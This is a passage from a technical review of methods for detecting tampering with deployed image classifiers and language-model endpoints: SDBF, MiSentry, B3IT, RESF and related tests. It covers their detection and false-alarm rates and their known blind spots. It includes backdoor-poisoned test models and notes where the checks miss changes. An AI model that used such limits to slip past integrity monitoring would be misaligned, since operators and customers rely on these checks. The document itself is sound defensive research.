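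SDBF's other component, the Max Boundary Coverage Strategy, is meant to spread the markers over different parts of the boundary. Its purpose is much the same as that of neuron cover in selecting sensitive samples. ImageNet has 499,500 possible pairs of classes, so even a large marker set can cover only a small share of the boundary.

### Results on ImageNet

The SDBF experiments on ImageNet also included MiSentry, a method from *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024). According to Hoque and colleagues, the owner first creates a "zoo" of modified copies of the model, then edits an image until the original and the copies disagree about it as much as possible. Like WGHT, MiSentry tries out tampering on private copies, but it constructs new markers instead of selecting existing images. It does not search for the decision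 boundary, and it keeps the entropy of each marker's prediction within the range found for ordinary images so that an uncertain prediction does not reveal the marker.

The table gives detection rates for one marker, with K = 10 for IBSF and SDBF.

| Tampering | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | MiSentry | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 35.4% | 42.5% | 84.9% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
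| Unlearning | 43.1% | 59.4% | 86.6% | 89.2% | 93.9% |
| Targeted attack | 50.2% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Online learning | 56.8% | 55.9% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| Backdoor | 67.1% | 82.4% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 93.3% |
| Pruning | 72.2% | 79.6% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Quantization | 81.2% | 88.3% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Bit flips | 91.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 94.2% |

Unlearning removes the influence of some training data from a model, and online learning keeps training it as new data arrive. The bit flips left the model unable to classify anything properly. All five methods detected the bit flips more than 91% of the time, and the choice of K made no consistent difference.

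The methods differ most on last-layer fine-tuning, where SDBF detected the change more than twice as often as sensitive samples or PublicCheck did. Its lead over IBSF is much smaller, at 2.7 points. If each rate is an average over 1,000 tests, as in the IBSF paper, that lead has a standard error of about 1.3 points, even before we allow for differences between the altered models. But SDBF was ahead in all eight rows, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

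SDBF's lead over IBSF is larger when fewer classes tie. At K = 4, SDBF detected last-layer fine-tuning 83.2% of the time and IBSF 68.9%. An owner could therefore get better detection from SDBF with four classes than from IBSF with six. All these rates are for a single marker, so they show little about the coverage strategy, which should help when a check uses several markers.

### Models trained to resist adversarial examples

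Some owners train their models on adversarial examples, so that small changes to an image are less likely to change its label. This adversarial training smooths the decision boundary, which might leave SDBF with no steep places to find. The SDBF experiments therefore included two large CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. The networks correctly classified 92.44% and 93.25% of ordinary test images, and 67.31% and 70.69% of images that an attacker had altered.

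The tampering was last-layer fine-tuning, and each check used one marker with K between 2 and 10. Adversarial training made SDBF markers slightly slower to produce and slightly reduced detection at K = 2. The method remained effective with more classes.

One possible reason is that adversarial training works on pairs of classes. Each adversarial example has a true class and a wrong class the attacker is aiming for, so the training smooths the boundary between those two. It does nothing specific to the places where three or more classes meet. The training also moves the two-way boundary further from natural images, so a marker may reach its perturbation limit before it reaches a point where the classes tie. The experiments did not separate these two effects, and covered only one training method and one kind of tampering.

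### One group's comparisons and an outside test

IBSF, MiSentry and SDBF all come from one research group. All five IBSF researchers also worked on MiSentry, and three worked on SDBF. The group also produced the figures for sensitive samples and PublicCheck in these comparisons. The researchers had more reason to tune their own methods than the older ones, and they chose the networks and the strength of the attacks, though this does not make the results wrong.

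Hoque and colleagues, a different group, measured flip rates for the same five methods. They used all nine combinations of three networks and three image collections, and created five altered models of each kind for every combination. They ran the published IBSF code but had to write their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry, and used K = 10 for SDBF.

| Tampering | Ordinary images | MiSentry | IBSF | SDBF |
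|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.24% | 0.50% | 15.47% | 21.36% |
| Targeted attack | 0.86% | 4.48% | 13.19% | 18.95% |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 38.71% | 76.25% | 79.42% |
| Bit flips | 2.33% | 10.02% | 47.24% | 48.01% |
| Quantization | 21.09% | 43.02% | 61.04% | 66.39% |
| Pruning | 11.61% | 28.06% | 61.39% | 62.04% |
| Average | 7.09% | 20.80% | 45.76% | 49.36% |

SDBF again came first for every kind of tampering, though it barely beat sensitive samples on the targeted attack (18.95% against 18.88%). IBSF was second in the other five rows. The evidence for the advantage of K-way boundaries therefore does not come only from the original group's experiments.

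The rates themselves are much lower, especially for last-layer fine-tuning. Hoque and colleagues stopped the fine-tuning as soon as it changed the model's prediction for one test input, or after 5,000 steps. It changed the predicted label of only about one in 400 ordinary images, so the alteration was very slight. This probably explains much of the gap, but MiSentry's drop from 84.9% to 0.50% is so large that differences between the two versions of the method may also have contributed.

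The outside test also somewhat supports the idea behind steep boundaries. Steepness should help most when the tampering is too weak to overcome a marker's margin. SDBF's flip rate was 38% higher than IBSF's for last-layer fine-tuning and 44% higher for the targeted attack, the two smallest changes, but only 1% to 9% higher for the other four changes.

The strength of the attack matters more to an owner than the choice between the two methods. At the 91.4% flip rate measured on ImageNet, two SDBF markers are enough to detect last-layer fine-tuning with 99% confidence. At a flip rate of 21.36%, the same check needs 20 markers, and more if the rate varies between models.

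## B3IT and RESF: boundary inputs for language model APIs

Because a language model's answers vary partly at random, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking; Chauvin and colleagues, February 2026) reduces this randomness as far as the service allows and looks for prompts whose answers still vary. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual randomness and tests whether the distribution of answers has shifted. Any customer can run B3IT from start to finish, but making RESF's markers requires the model's weights.

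### Next-token prediction and temperature

A language model performs a classification each time it chooses a token, with its vocabulary as the set of classes. B3IT uses only the first token of the answer, and RESF does the same by default, so each query yields one label.

The service draws this label at random, according to the probabilities. The temperature, T, sets how random the draw is, because the software divides every logit by T before it applies the softmax:

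pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely token. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1, unless several tokens tie for the highest logit.

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance and the first leads by a logit gap of d. Its probability is

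1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

At an exact tie, d is zero and each token has a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. Suppose someone alters the model and the first token's logit rises by 0.01. At T = 1, its probability becomes 0.5025. A customer would need about 430,000 answers to detect the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. At T = 0.001, the probability becomes 0.99995, and six answers are enough, because an even tie would give six identical answers only 3% of the time.

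If the first token had started with a lead of 1, the same change would raise its probability from 0.731 to 0.733 at T = 1. At T = 0.001, the customer would see the first token every time, both before and after the change.

Chauvin and colleagues define a border input as a prompt with more than one top token. It is a marker that lies on a language model's decision boundary.

### Signal, noise and the zero-temperature limit

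The theorem about ties mentioned in connection with TamperNN comes from a comparison of signal and noise. Chauvin and colleagues model tampering as a small step of size ε in some direction h through the space of possible weights. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how fast each token's probability changes with each weight, so Jh is the rate at which this particular tampering moves the probabilities. That is the signal. The noise is the random variation in the sampled answers. The Fisher information matrix, written I here, measures how precisely a sample of answers reveals the underlying probabilities. Together they give the squared signal-to-noise ratio:

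SNR² = (Jh)ᵀ I (Jh)

If a customer collects n answers and accepts a false-alarm rate of α, even the best possible test misses a small change with a probability of approximately

P( N(0,1) ≤ Q_α − ε √n · SNR )

Here N(0,1) is a standard normal variable, and Q_α is the value it exceeds with probability α. Doubling the SNR therefore cuts the required number of answers to a quarter.

For a model that ends in a softmax, the expression becomes much simpler. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the tampering moves the logit of token i. Then

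SNR² = Var(δ) / T²

where the variance weights each token by its probability. With two tokens, the variance is p(1 − p)(δ₁ − δ₂)². Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects on the ratio. It shrinks T², which raises the SNR, but it also pushes p towards 1 if one token leads, and p(1 − p) then falls exponentially. At an exact tie, p stays at 0.5, so only the first effect remains.

The table follows from this formula for two tokens, with δ₁ − δ₂ equal to 1.

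| Temperature | SNR² at an exact tie | SNR² at a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 19.7 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | practically zero |

A near-tie is therefore most sensitive to tampering at a temperature of about 0.42 times its margin, while an exact tie becomes more sensitive as the temperature falls. Tampering escapes detection only in the rare directions h that move all the tied logits by the same amount.

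Chauvin and colleagues observed many exact ties between logits, which would practically never occur if logits were arbitrary real numbers. They attribute the ties to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to small numerical differences between calls. They also found that many services behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, perhaps because the software handles zero as a special case.

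### How B3IT finds border inputs

B3IT requires no weights, gradients or probabilities. The customer proceeds as follows:

1. The customer lists very short prompts, ideally of a single token each.
2. They send each prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and read the first token of each answer.
3. They keep the prompt as a border input if the three answers are not all the same, and continue until they have enough, usually five.
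4. They send each border input another 50 times and record how often each token comes back.
5. At every later check, they send each border input three times and compare the answers with the record.

The search misses a prompt when all three answers are identical. This happens 25% of the time for an even two-way tie and about 73% of the time when answers split 90 to 10. The search is therefore more likely to find even ties, which are also the most useful markers.

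Chauvin and colleagues chose three tries per prompt by calculating the expected number of requests needed to find one border input. If a share f of the candidates are border inputs with two equally likely answers, and the customer stops as soon as two answers differ, this number is 4/f with at most two tries and 4/f − 2/3 with at most three. Four tries are better only if more than 75% of the candidates are border inputs. At f = 1%, two tries take 400 requests, three take 399.3 and four take about 456. The small advantage of three tries over two disappears if the customer always sends all three requests, as in the published algorithm.

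### Comparing new answers with the record

Near zero temperature, a border input should return each of its tied tokens about equally often while the tie holds, and usually only one of them once the tie is broken. The simplest version of B3IT raises an alarm if any token appears only in the recorded answers or only in the new ones. Chauvin and colleagues prove that no other test can do better by more than a constant factor when a two-way tie collapses to a single token.

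With only three new answers per marker, this test would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks, because at least one of five intact two-way ties would often give three identical answers by chance. The customer would need ten answers per marker to reduce that to about 1%.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. If the record is split 50 to 50 and the new answers are split two to one, the distance is 0.17. Three identical answers give 0.5, and three answers that never appeared in the record give 1. The customer averages the distance over all the markers. If the model is intact and there are five markers, all even ties, the average is typically around 0.25. It reaches 0.5 only if all five markers give three identical answers, which happens about once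 in 1,000 checks.

### Tests on deliberately altered models

The controlled tests used TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered language models. Chauvin and colleagues took nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights and made variants of each by fine-tuning it for 1 to 4,096 steps, removing between a millionth of its weights and all of them, or adding random noise of various strengths. Of the 20,000 candidate prompts per model, 105 to 1,182 (0.5% to 5.9%) were border inputs.

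They compared B3IT with these three methods:

- Log-probability tracking, from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends one short prompt repeatedly and compares the average log probabilities of the most likely first tokens.
- Model Equality Testing (MET) samples longer texts from two services, or from one service at two times, and tests whether both sets come from the same distribution.
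- MMLU-ALG compares a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions before and after.

The evaluation used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen check on an altered model produces a higher score than one on the original. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. B3IT reached 0.90 with five prompts and three answers each, and 0.87 on models that had undergone a single step of fine-tuning. Log-probability tracking did slightly better overall, but it needs more information from the service. For a fixed number of queries, more prompts worked better than more answers per prompt. Five prompts with ten answers each outperformed one prompt with 50 answers.

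The claimed 30-fold cost reduction comes from a comparison with MET. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly B3IT checks would cost $2.20 a year. For the same amount, MET at zero temperature reached an AUC of only 0.61. At $67 a year, its AUC rose to 0.88, still just below B3IT's. Most of the saving comes from shorter queries, since B3IT sends about one token and reads one. The 30-fold figure covers only the repeated checks, but the initial search and the record added less than half a cent per service in the live tests.

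A customer cannot work out how many false alarms to expect from an AUC of 0.90, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds. Checking hourly means 8,760 checks a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. The AUC also depends on the benchmark's mix of tiny and enormous alterations.

### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one provider. The endpoints covered 78 models and 34 providers, and were reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of endpoints, and with 2,000 they found one on 76%. The share rose to 78% when they included models that always write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They found five or more border inputs on 66% to 69% of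 endpoints.

These shares apply to inexpensive endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues had excluded any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, and any that returned more than one token when asked for one. Two of the remaining endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible.

The monitoring experiment used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which (57%) had at least one border input at zero temperature. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the search found 50 border inputs in 4,720 requests to Anthropic's own endpoint, but none in nearly 15,000 requests to Amazon's. Across all models, a border input on one provider's endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model. For endpoints serving different models, the odds ratio was only 1.07. A customer therefore has to search each endpoint separately.

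Chauvin and colleagues checked the 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four, and they found eight. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of these changes: the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two more changes affected a DeepSeek model at other providers around the time Together AI replaced the same model, but this timing is only indirect support.

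Nobody knows which endpoints stayed the same, so the experiment cannot give a false-alarm rate. The four-day rule makes it very unlikely that random sampling alone caused the eight alarms, but it can miss real changes. If every marker starts producing only one of its two original tokens, the average distance will be close to 0.5 and may stay just under the threshold.

The log-probability study followed more endpoints for longer. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's average log probabilities with the next day's and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in models with openly published weights. They asked four providers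 about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so none of those changes has a confirmed cause.

That amounts to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 2.4 for the eight changes that B3IT found. The endpoints, dates and thresholds all differed, so the gap does not show that B3IT is more sensitive.

*AgentProv* (2026) reports that MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as differing from the reference.

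One-token checks stay cheap only if providers keep allowing one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A B3IT user could still read the first token but would have to pay for the other 15.

### RESF: markers made by the model's owner

RESF (regularized-entropy-sensitive fingerprinting) comes from the group behind IBSF and SDBF. The owner uses the original weights to search for a prompt x that maximises

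J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λ H(x)

where H is the entropy of the next token's distribution and ∇H lists how fast this entropy changes with each weight. The first term rewards prompts whose answers respond strongly to weight changes. The second penalises uncertainty, because an intact model's answers to a high-entropy prompt vary a great deal by themselves. The constant λ sets the balance. IBSF, by contrast, maximises the entropy itself.

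Ideally, Hu and colleagues would maximise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after tampering. For small changes, this divergence depends on the Fisher information of the weights, which takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. They show that the size of the entropy gradient sets a lower bound on the Fisher information, so they use the gradient as a substitute that takes less computation.

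This choice moves the markers away from exact ties. With two tokens and a margin of d at T = 1, the entropy changes with the margin at a rate of d·p(1 − p), where p is either token's probability. The rate is zero at a tie, where entropy peaks. The rate is highest at a margin of about 1.54, where the tokens have probabilities of 82% and 18%, and the entropy penalty pushes the preferred margin higher still. An RESF marker is therefore a prompt with one clearly most likely token and a few credible alternatives, unlike the ideal B3IT marker, whose top tokens are tied.

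To make a marker, the owner first optimises the prompt as a list of continuous numbers for 500 steps, then takes another 200 steps to turn it into real tokens while preserving its sensitivity. For a model with 7 billion weights, making 100 markers took about eight hours on two graphics processors. The markers read like gibberish. A typical 20-token marker had a perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, of 5,729, compared with 22 for ordinary text. Spreading the marker's tokens through 100 tokens of natural text reduced the perplexity to 32.

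### Telling tampering from a change of temperature

For each marker, the owner records the most likely next tokens and their probabilities at a fairly high temperature (0.7 in the experiments). A verifier then sends the marker up to 100 times and applies two rules.

One rule checks for tokens outside the recorded list. If such tokens had a combined probability of 0.1% in the original model, the test raises an alarm when one appears in the first 11 answers. An unmodified model would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time.

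The other rule, which applies after 30 answers, tests the shape of the distribution. Lowering the temperature raises every recorded probability to some power β of at least 1 and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2% at β = 2. The verifier finds the β that best fits the answers and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the remaining differences are too large to be chance. No value of β can make the second token more likely than the first, so a swap indicates tampering. But if the list contains only two tokens, tampering that raises the probability of the more likely one is indistinguishable from a lower temperature.

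The paper's theoretical limit on random variation is wrong. Hu and colleagues state that an intact model outputs a token other than its most likely one with a probability of at most H / log |V|, where H is the entropy and |V| is the vocabulary size. If two tokens each have a 50% probability and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, this limit is 6%, but the true probability is 50%. The proof treats an even spread of the remaining probability as the worst case, when it is the best case. A limit of 1 − exp(−H) holds, so low entropy still limits the variation, but much less tightly. The measured false-alarm rates do not depend on the proof.

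### RESF detection rates

Hu and colleagues tested five open models (two Qwen, two Llama and one Mistral) with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, updating all the weights, only the last three layers, or a small set of added weights (LoRA). In the poisoning tests, 10% of those examples carried a backdoor. They also quantized the models and swapped one for another. The table gives the range across the models.

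| Tampering | One marker | Five markers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 75–88% | at least 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 50–73% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 32–64% | 97.8–99.99% |
| Poisoning, all weights | 76–89% | at least 99.99% |
| Poisoning, LoRA | 35–55% | 96.4–99.99% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 38–82% | 97.0–99.99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 62–86% | at least 99.99% |
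| Replacement by another model | 64–93% | at least 99.99% |
| False alarms on intact models | 0.24–1.52% | 0.01–0.54% |

LoRA was the hardest kind of training to detect, as it was for log-probability tracking. In the tracking study, Chauvin and colleagues found that 256 steps of training moved the weights of one small model 250 times less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

The two terms of the objective work better together. On poisoned copies of the smallest Qwen model, with all weights updated, one RESF marker detected 89% of cases, compared with 64% for markers that only maximised the gradient and 43% for those that only minimised the entropy. Unoptimised prompts detected 24%, and adapted versions of sensitive samples and PublicCheck detected 15% and 11%.

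Using five markers instead of one raised the reported detection rate from 32% to 97.8% and lowered the false-alarm rate for the smallest Qwen model from 1.52% to 0.54%. If markers fired independently and an alarm from any one were enough, the detection rate would be only about 85% and the false-alarm rate would rise to about 7%. Hu and colleagues must therefore combine the evidence in some other way, and the five-marker rates depend on that method.

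Detection declined at low temperatures, where the less likely tokens rarely appear, but five markers still detected more than 84% of the poisoned models at a temperature of 0.1. At temperatures above the recorded one, the false alarm rate rose, reaching 2.12% at 1.

### Later change tests

Several groups published related tests after February 2026, but most address slightly different questions. The closest to B3IT is Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It sends the same fixed prompts to every endpoint, so the customer does not have to find border inputs or, as Leshin and colleagues point out, search for new ones after each change. But each check takes 800 short requests, compared with 15 for B3IT.

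In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live endpoints for the model Kimi K2, almost every check of the provider DeepInfra in November 2025 signalled a change, while the endpoint of the model's developer, Moonshot, remained stable. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct even though nobody had tampered with the model.

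Other tests compare a suspect endpoint with a trusted one instead of with its own earlier answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask both endpoints to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compare how often each option comes back. They tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. A different system prompt or other setting could also make the test flag the correct model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) uses similar one-word answers to identify the model behind an endpoint. He found a flagship endpoint, sold under a proprietary brand, whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

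*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for substituted models and includes the live false-alarm measurements that the B3IT study lacks. On 17 Qwen and nine Gemma endpoints from real providers, the highest endpoint false-alarm rate in each test group ranged from 0.2% to 6.9%.

None of this work independently replicates B3IT. Leshin and colleagues compared the designs without running B3IT, and *KBF* left methods that rely on an endpoint's own history out of its experiments. The evidence for B3IT's detection rates therefore still comes mainly from the group that invented it, and the same is true of RESF.

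### What an outside customer can do with each method

| Method | What the customer needs | Requests per check | What the answers are compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3IT | First output token, low temperature | 15 | The same endpoint earlier |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the top tokens | 10 in the benchmark | The same endpoint earlier |
| Stability Monitor | Short text answers | 800 | The same endpoint earlier |
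| Test by Miao and colleagues | Short text answers, a trusted endpoint | 250 | The trusted endpoint |
| RESF | Markers and records from the owner | Up to 100 per marker | The original model |

A customer can start using B3IT immediately on most inexpensive endpoints without the owner's help. Log-probability tracking is better where the service supports it, but only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Like PublicCheck markers made without a trusted copy, both methods miss any change made before the customer's record begins.

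RESF can detect an earlier change at the first check because its record comes from the owner's copy. This requires an owner who is willing to make markers and a trusted third party to store and distribute them. If the model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware could also make the markers. If the model is closed and its owner also runs the service, the customer would have to rely on the company being tested for both the markers and the recorded answers.

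## How close to the boundary a marker should sit

B3IT treats each answer as a random draw, so it can handle a service whose answers vary. The checks for image classifiers store one label per marker and raise an alarm at the first change, so they work only if an unaltered model always gives a marker the same label. Whether it does depends on the marker's margin. A narrow margin lets a marker detect smaller tampering, but if the margin is too narrow, the label also flips when the provider moves the model to another machine or when a software library adds the same numbers in a different order.

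### Why an unaltered model can change its answer

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Half precision, a 16-bit format, cannot represent 2,049, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. A large network does millions of additions for each image, and a graphics processor splits them among many small units and combines the partial sums in whatever order is fastest. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason one language model produces different logits on different serving systems. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) adds compiler choice and mixed number formats as causes, and notes that such differences are harmless while the margin is large.

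The order can also vary on a single machine. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) cites research that attributes this to auto-tuning, in which the software times several versions of an operation just before running it and keeps the fastest for that hardware and input shape. The shape includes the number of images in a batch, so a marker's logits may depend on how many other customers' requests the server processes with it.

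Image preprocessing can cause larger shifts. A server usually decodes and resizes an image before passing it to the model, and two libraries may produce values that differ by one brightness level out of 255 on some pixels. In the classifier with two weights, changing one coordinate by one level changes g by about 0.004. That can flip the label of a marker with a margin of 0.001, but not one with a margin of 0.02.

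The number format gives a rough idea of how large the rounding noise can be. For logits between 8 and 16, neighbouring values are about 0.000001 apart in the 32-bit format, 0.008 apart in half precision and 0.06 apart in bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in language models. If a service stores its logits in bfloat16, two classes in that range either tie exactly or differ by at least 0.06, so a margin of 0.01 is impossible. Small networks in higher precision have much less rounding noise. In the traffic-sign network of Docena and colleagues, for example, switching between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic would shift the logit gap near the boundary by less than 0.00004.

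Numerical differences also cause some of the faults that users report. *Ekka* (2026) analysed 70 reports of silent errors in language model serving software and attributed about 19.4% of them to numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the program's logic. This is a share of reported faults, so a verifier cannot use it to estimate how often an ordinary marker would flip.

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, looked for such flips on purpose, constructing inputs whose predicted label alone reveals which kind of machine is running a model. *iNNformant* (2021) explains that these inputs are hard to find because they must lie in the thin strip between the boundaries that two machines compute for the same weights, whereas an adversarial example can lie anywhere beyond the boundary. An ordinary photograph will almost never land in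 that strip, but a marker that an algorithm has pushed towards an exact tie may well do so.

### The trade-off in numbers

This example uses made-up numbers. Suppose tampering shifts a marker's margin, the gap between its two highest logits, by a normal random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Moving the intact model to a different machine shifts the margin in the same way, but with a standard deviation of only 0.001. A marker flips when the shift pushes its margin below zero. The false-alarm column assumes ten markers, independent noise and an alarm at the first flip.

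| Margin | Flips under tampering | Flips from noise | False alarm with ten markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9% | practically never | practically never |
| 0.01 | 46.0% | practically never | practically never |
| 0.003 | 48.8% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 0.001 | 49.6% | 15.9% | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 99.8% |

Reducing the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 nearly triples the flip rate under tampering without adding false alarms. Reducing it further to 0.001 raises the flip rate by less than four percentage points and makes the check useless. The flip rate cannot exceed 50% in this example, so once the margin is well below the typical effect of tampering, reducing it further adds almost nothing to the flip rate.

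The best margin therefore lies between the scale of the noise and the scale of the shift caused by tampering, which here differ by a factor of 100. Weaker tampering brings the two scales closer together. If tampering shifted the logit gap with a standard deviation of only 0.002, the flip rate, ignoring noise, would be about 31% at a margin of 0.001 and about 7% at a margin of 0.003. The verifier would then have to choose between missing the tampering and raising frequent false alarms.

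Markers at ties between many classes are also sensitive to noise. At an exact ten-way tie, noise of any size that moves the ten logits independently changes the top class 90% of the time, just as tampering does. SDBF prefers markers with large logits, which make them sensitive to an attack but probably also to noise, because rounding errors grow roughly in proportion to the numbers involved.

### The claim that false alarms cannot happen

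Le Merrer and Trédan write that "false positives cannot happen" if the original model is deterministic. They argue that because the owner knows the original labels, any change in a label is by definition evidence of tampering. He et al. likewise say that sensitive samples raise no false alarms because a network's predictions are deterministic, and they later call this a guarantee.

Both claims are correct about the classifier as a mathematical function, which assigns one label to each input. But a deployed classifier runs on a particular machine, and two machines can compute slightly different functions from the same weights, even if each is perfectly deterministic. If the owner's computer always gives a marker label A and the provider's always gives it label B, the check will report tampering with a model that nobody has altered. Schlögl and colleagues constructed inputs that show this can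 happen.

He and colleagues ran their experiments on one server with one graphics processor, so they could not have seen the problem. Their claim is still close to true for many of their markers. Their method does not aim for a tie, so a typical sensitive sample probably has a margin well above the rounding noise of 32-bit arithmetic. A safer claim is that false alarms are rare when the margin is wide and the owner and provider use the same software and number format.

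He and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot distinguish an authorised update from an attack, but the owner knows about an authorised update. A cloud provider usually doesn't tell the owner when it installs a new driver or switches to a different type of processor.

### How the methods set the margin

None of TamperNN's algorithms sets a minimum margin. BADV perturbs every image in the batch by the same amount, ε, and increases ε until enough images change class. Le Merrer and Trédan set ε to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.14 for their three digit-recognition networks, so that each yielded at least 200 adversarial examples from 10,000 images. WGHT sets the strength of its weight noise in the same way, to produce just over 100 markers. Some of the resulting markers lie just past the boundary or just short of it, while others lie further away.

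If the margins in such a set were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise were as in the example above, about one marker in 2,500 would flip when the intact model moved to another machine. A check with 100 markers would then raise a false alarm about 4% of the time, compared with 82% before. The few markers with the narrowest margins would cause almost all of these false alarms.

IBSF carries a greater risk because its search moves toward an exact tie. In the two-weight classifier, four rounds of search left a margin of 0.05, and each further round halves it. Six more rounds would reduce the margin to 0.0008, less than the noise in the example. In practice, the limit on the perturbation or the rounding of pixels to 256 levels may stop a marker short of that, but the entropy objective always improves with another step closer. PublicCheck scatters its markers randomly around the boundary,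 so its noise scale σ affects both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

### Ways to avoid false alarms

The simplest remedy is for an owner who can read the logits to set a minimum margin and discard every marker below it. In the evenly spread set, discarding margins below 0.005 removes one marker in 200 and practically eliminates false alarms from noise. To choose this minimum, the owner can estimate the noise by running the intact model on several machines, in different batch sizes and with the provider's own preprocessing. The owner should also discard any marker whose label changes in these trials.

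A customer who sees only labels cannot measure a margin, but can send each marker several times and take the majority label. At a margin of 0.001, nine repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority from 15.9% to 0.7%, if the noise is independent between calls. A test with ten markers would then take 90 queries and raise a false alarm about 7% of the time. Repetition helps with noise that changes between calls, such as the effect of batching, but not with a fixed difference between two machines, because the provider's machine then returns the same unexpected label all nine times.

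The verifier can also require more than one flip before raising an alarm. With ten markers at a margin of 0.001, requiring five flips gives a false-alarm rate of 1.3% but detects the tampering in only 61% of checks. Markers at a margin of 0.003 have the same false-alarm rate with a single flip and detect the tampering 99.9% of the time. To reach 99% detection and 1% false alarms at the narrower margin, the verifier would need roughly 36 markers. A higher threshold also misses attacks that affect only a few markers, so it is most useful when the owner cannot measure the margins or does not trust the estimate of the noise.

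### Ownership fingerprints

Owners also use inputs near the decision boundary to find stolen models. A thief will often fine-tune or prune a copied classifier before offering it as a service, and the owner still wants to recognise the copy. The labels recorded for these inputs therefore have to stay the same under the changes that a tampering marker is supposed to reveal.

Before TamperNN, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) used adversarial examples near the boundary as a watermark in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*. They fine-tuned the model until it returned these inputs to their original classes. The owner can later send the inputs to a suspicious service and count how many get the expected answer. Le Merrer and Trédan used this kind of watermarking as one of the attacks in their TamperNN tests. It probably also returned BADV's markers to their original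 classes, which would explain the markers' 86% flip rate on the recurrent network.

*IPGuard*, which Cao, Jia and Gong released in 2019, leaves the model unchanged. The owner searches for inputs near the model's existing boundary, records their labels and counts how many of them a suspicious model reproduces. The boundary is useful because two networks trained independently on the same task agree on easy images but have different boundaries. An input very close to the boundary distinguishes the owner's model from an independent one, but its label may flip as soon as the thief fine-tunes the copy. An input far from the boundary keeps its label after fine-tuning, but an unrelated model is more likely to give it the same label, which could lead to a false accusation.

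### How AnaFP bounds the distance

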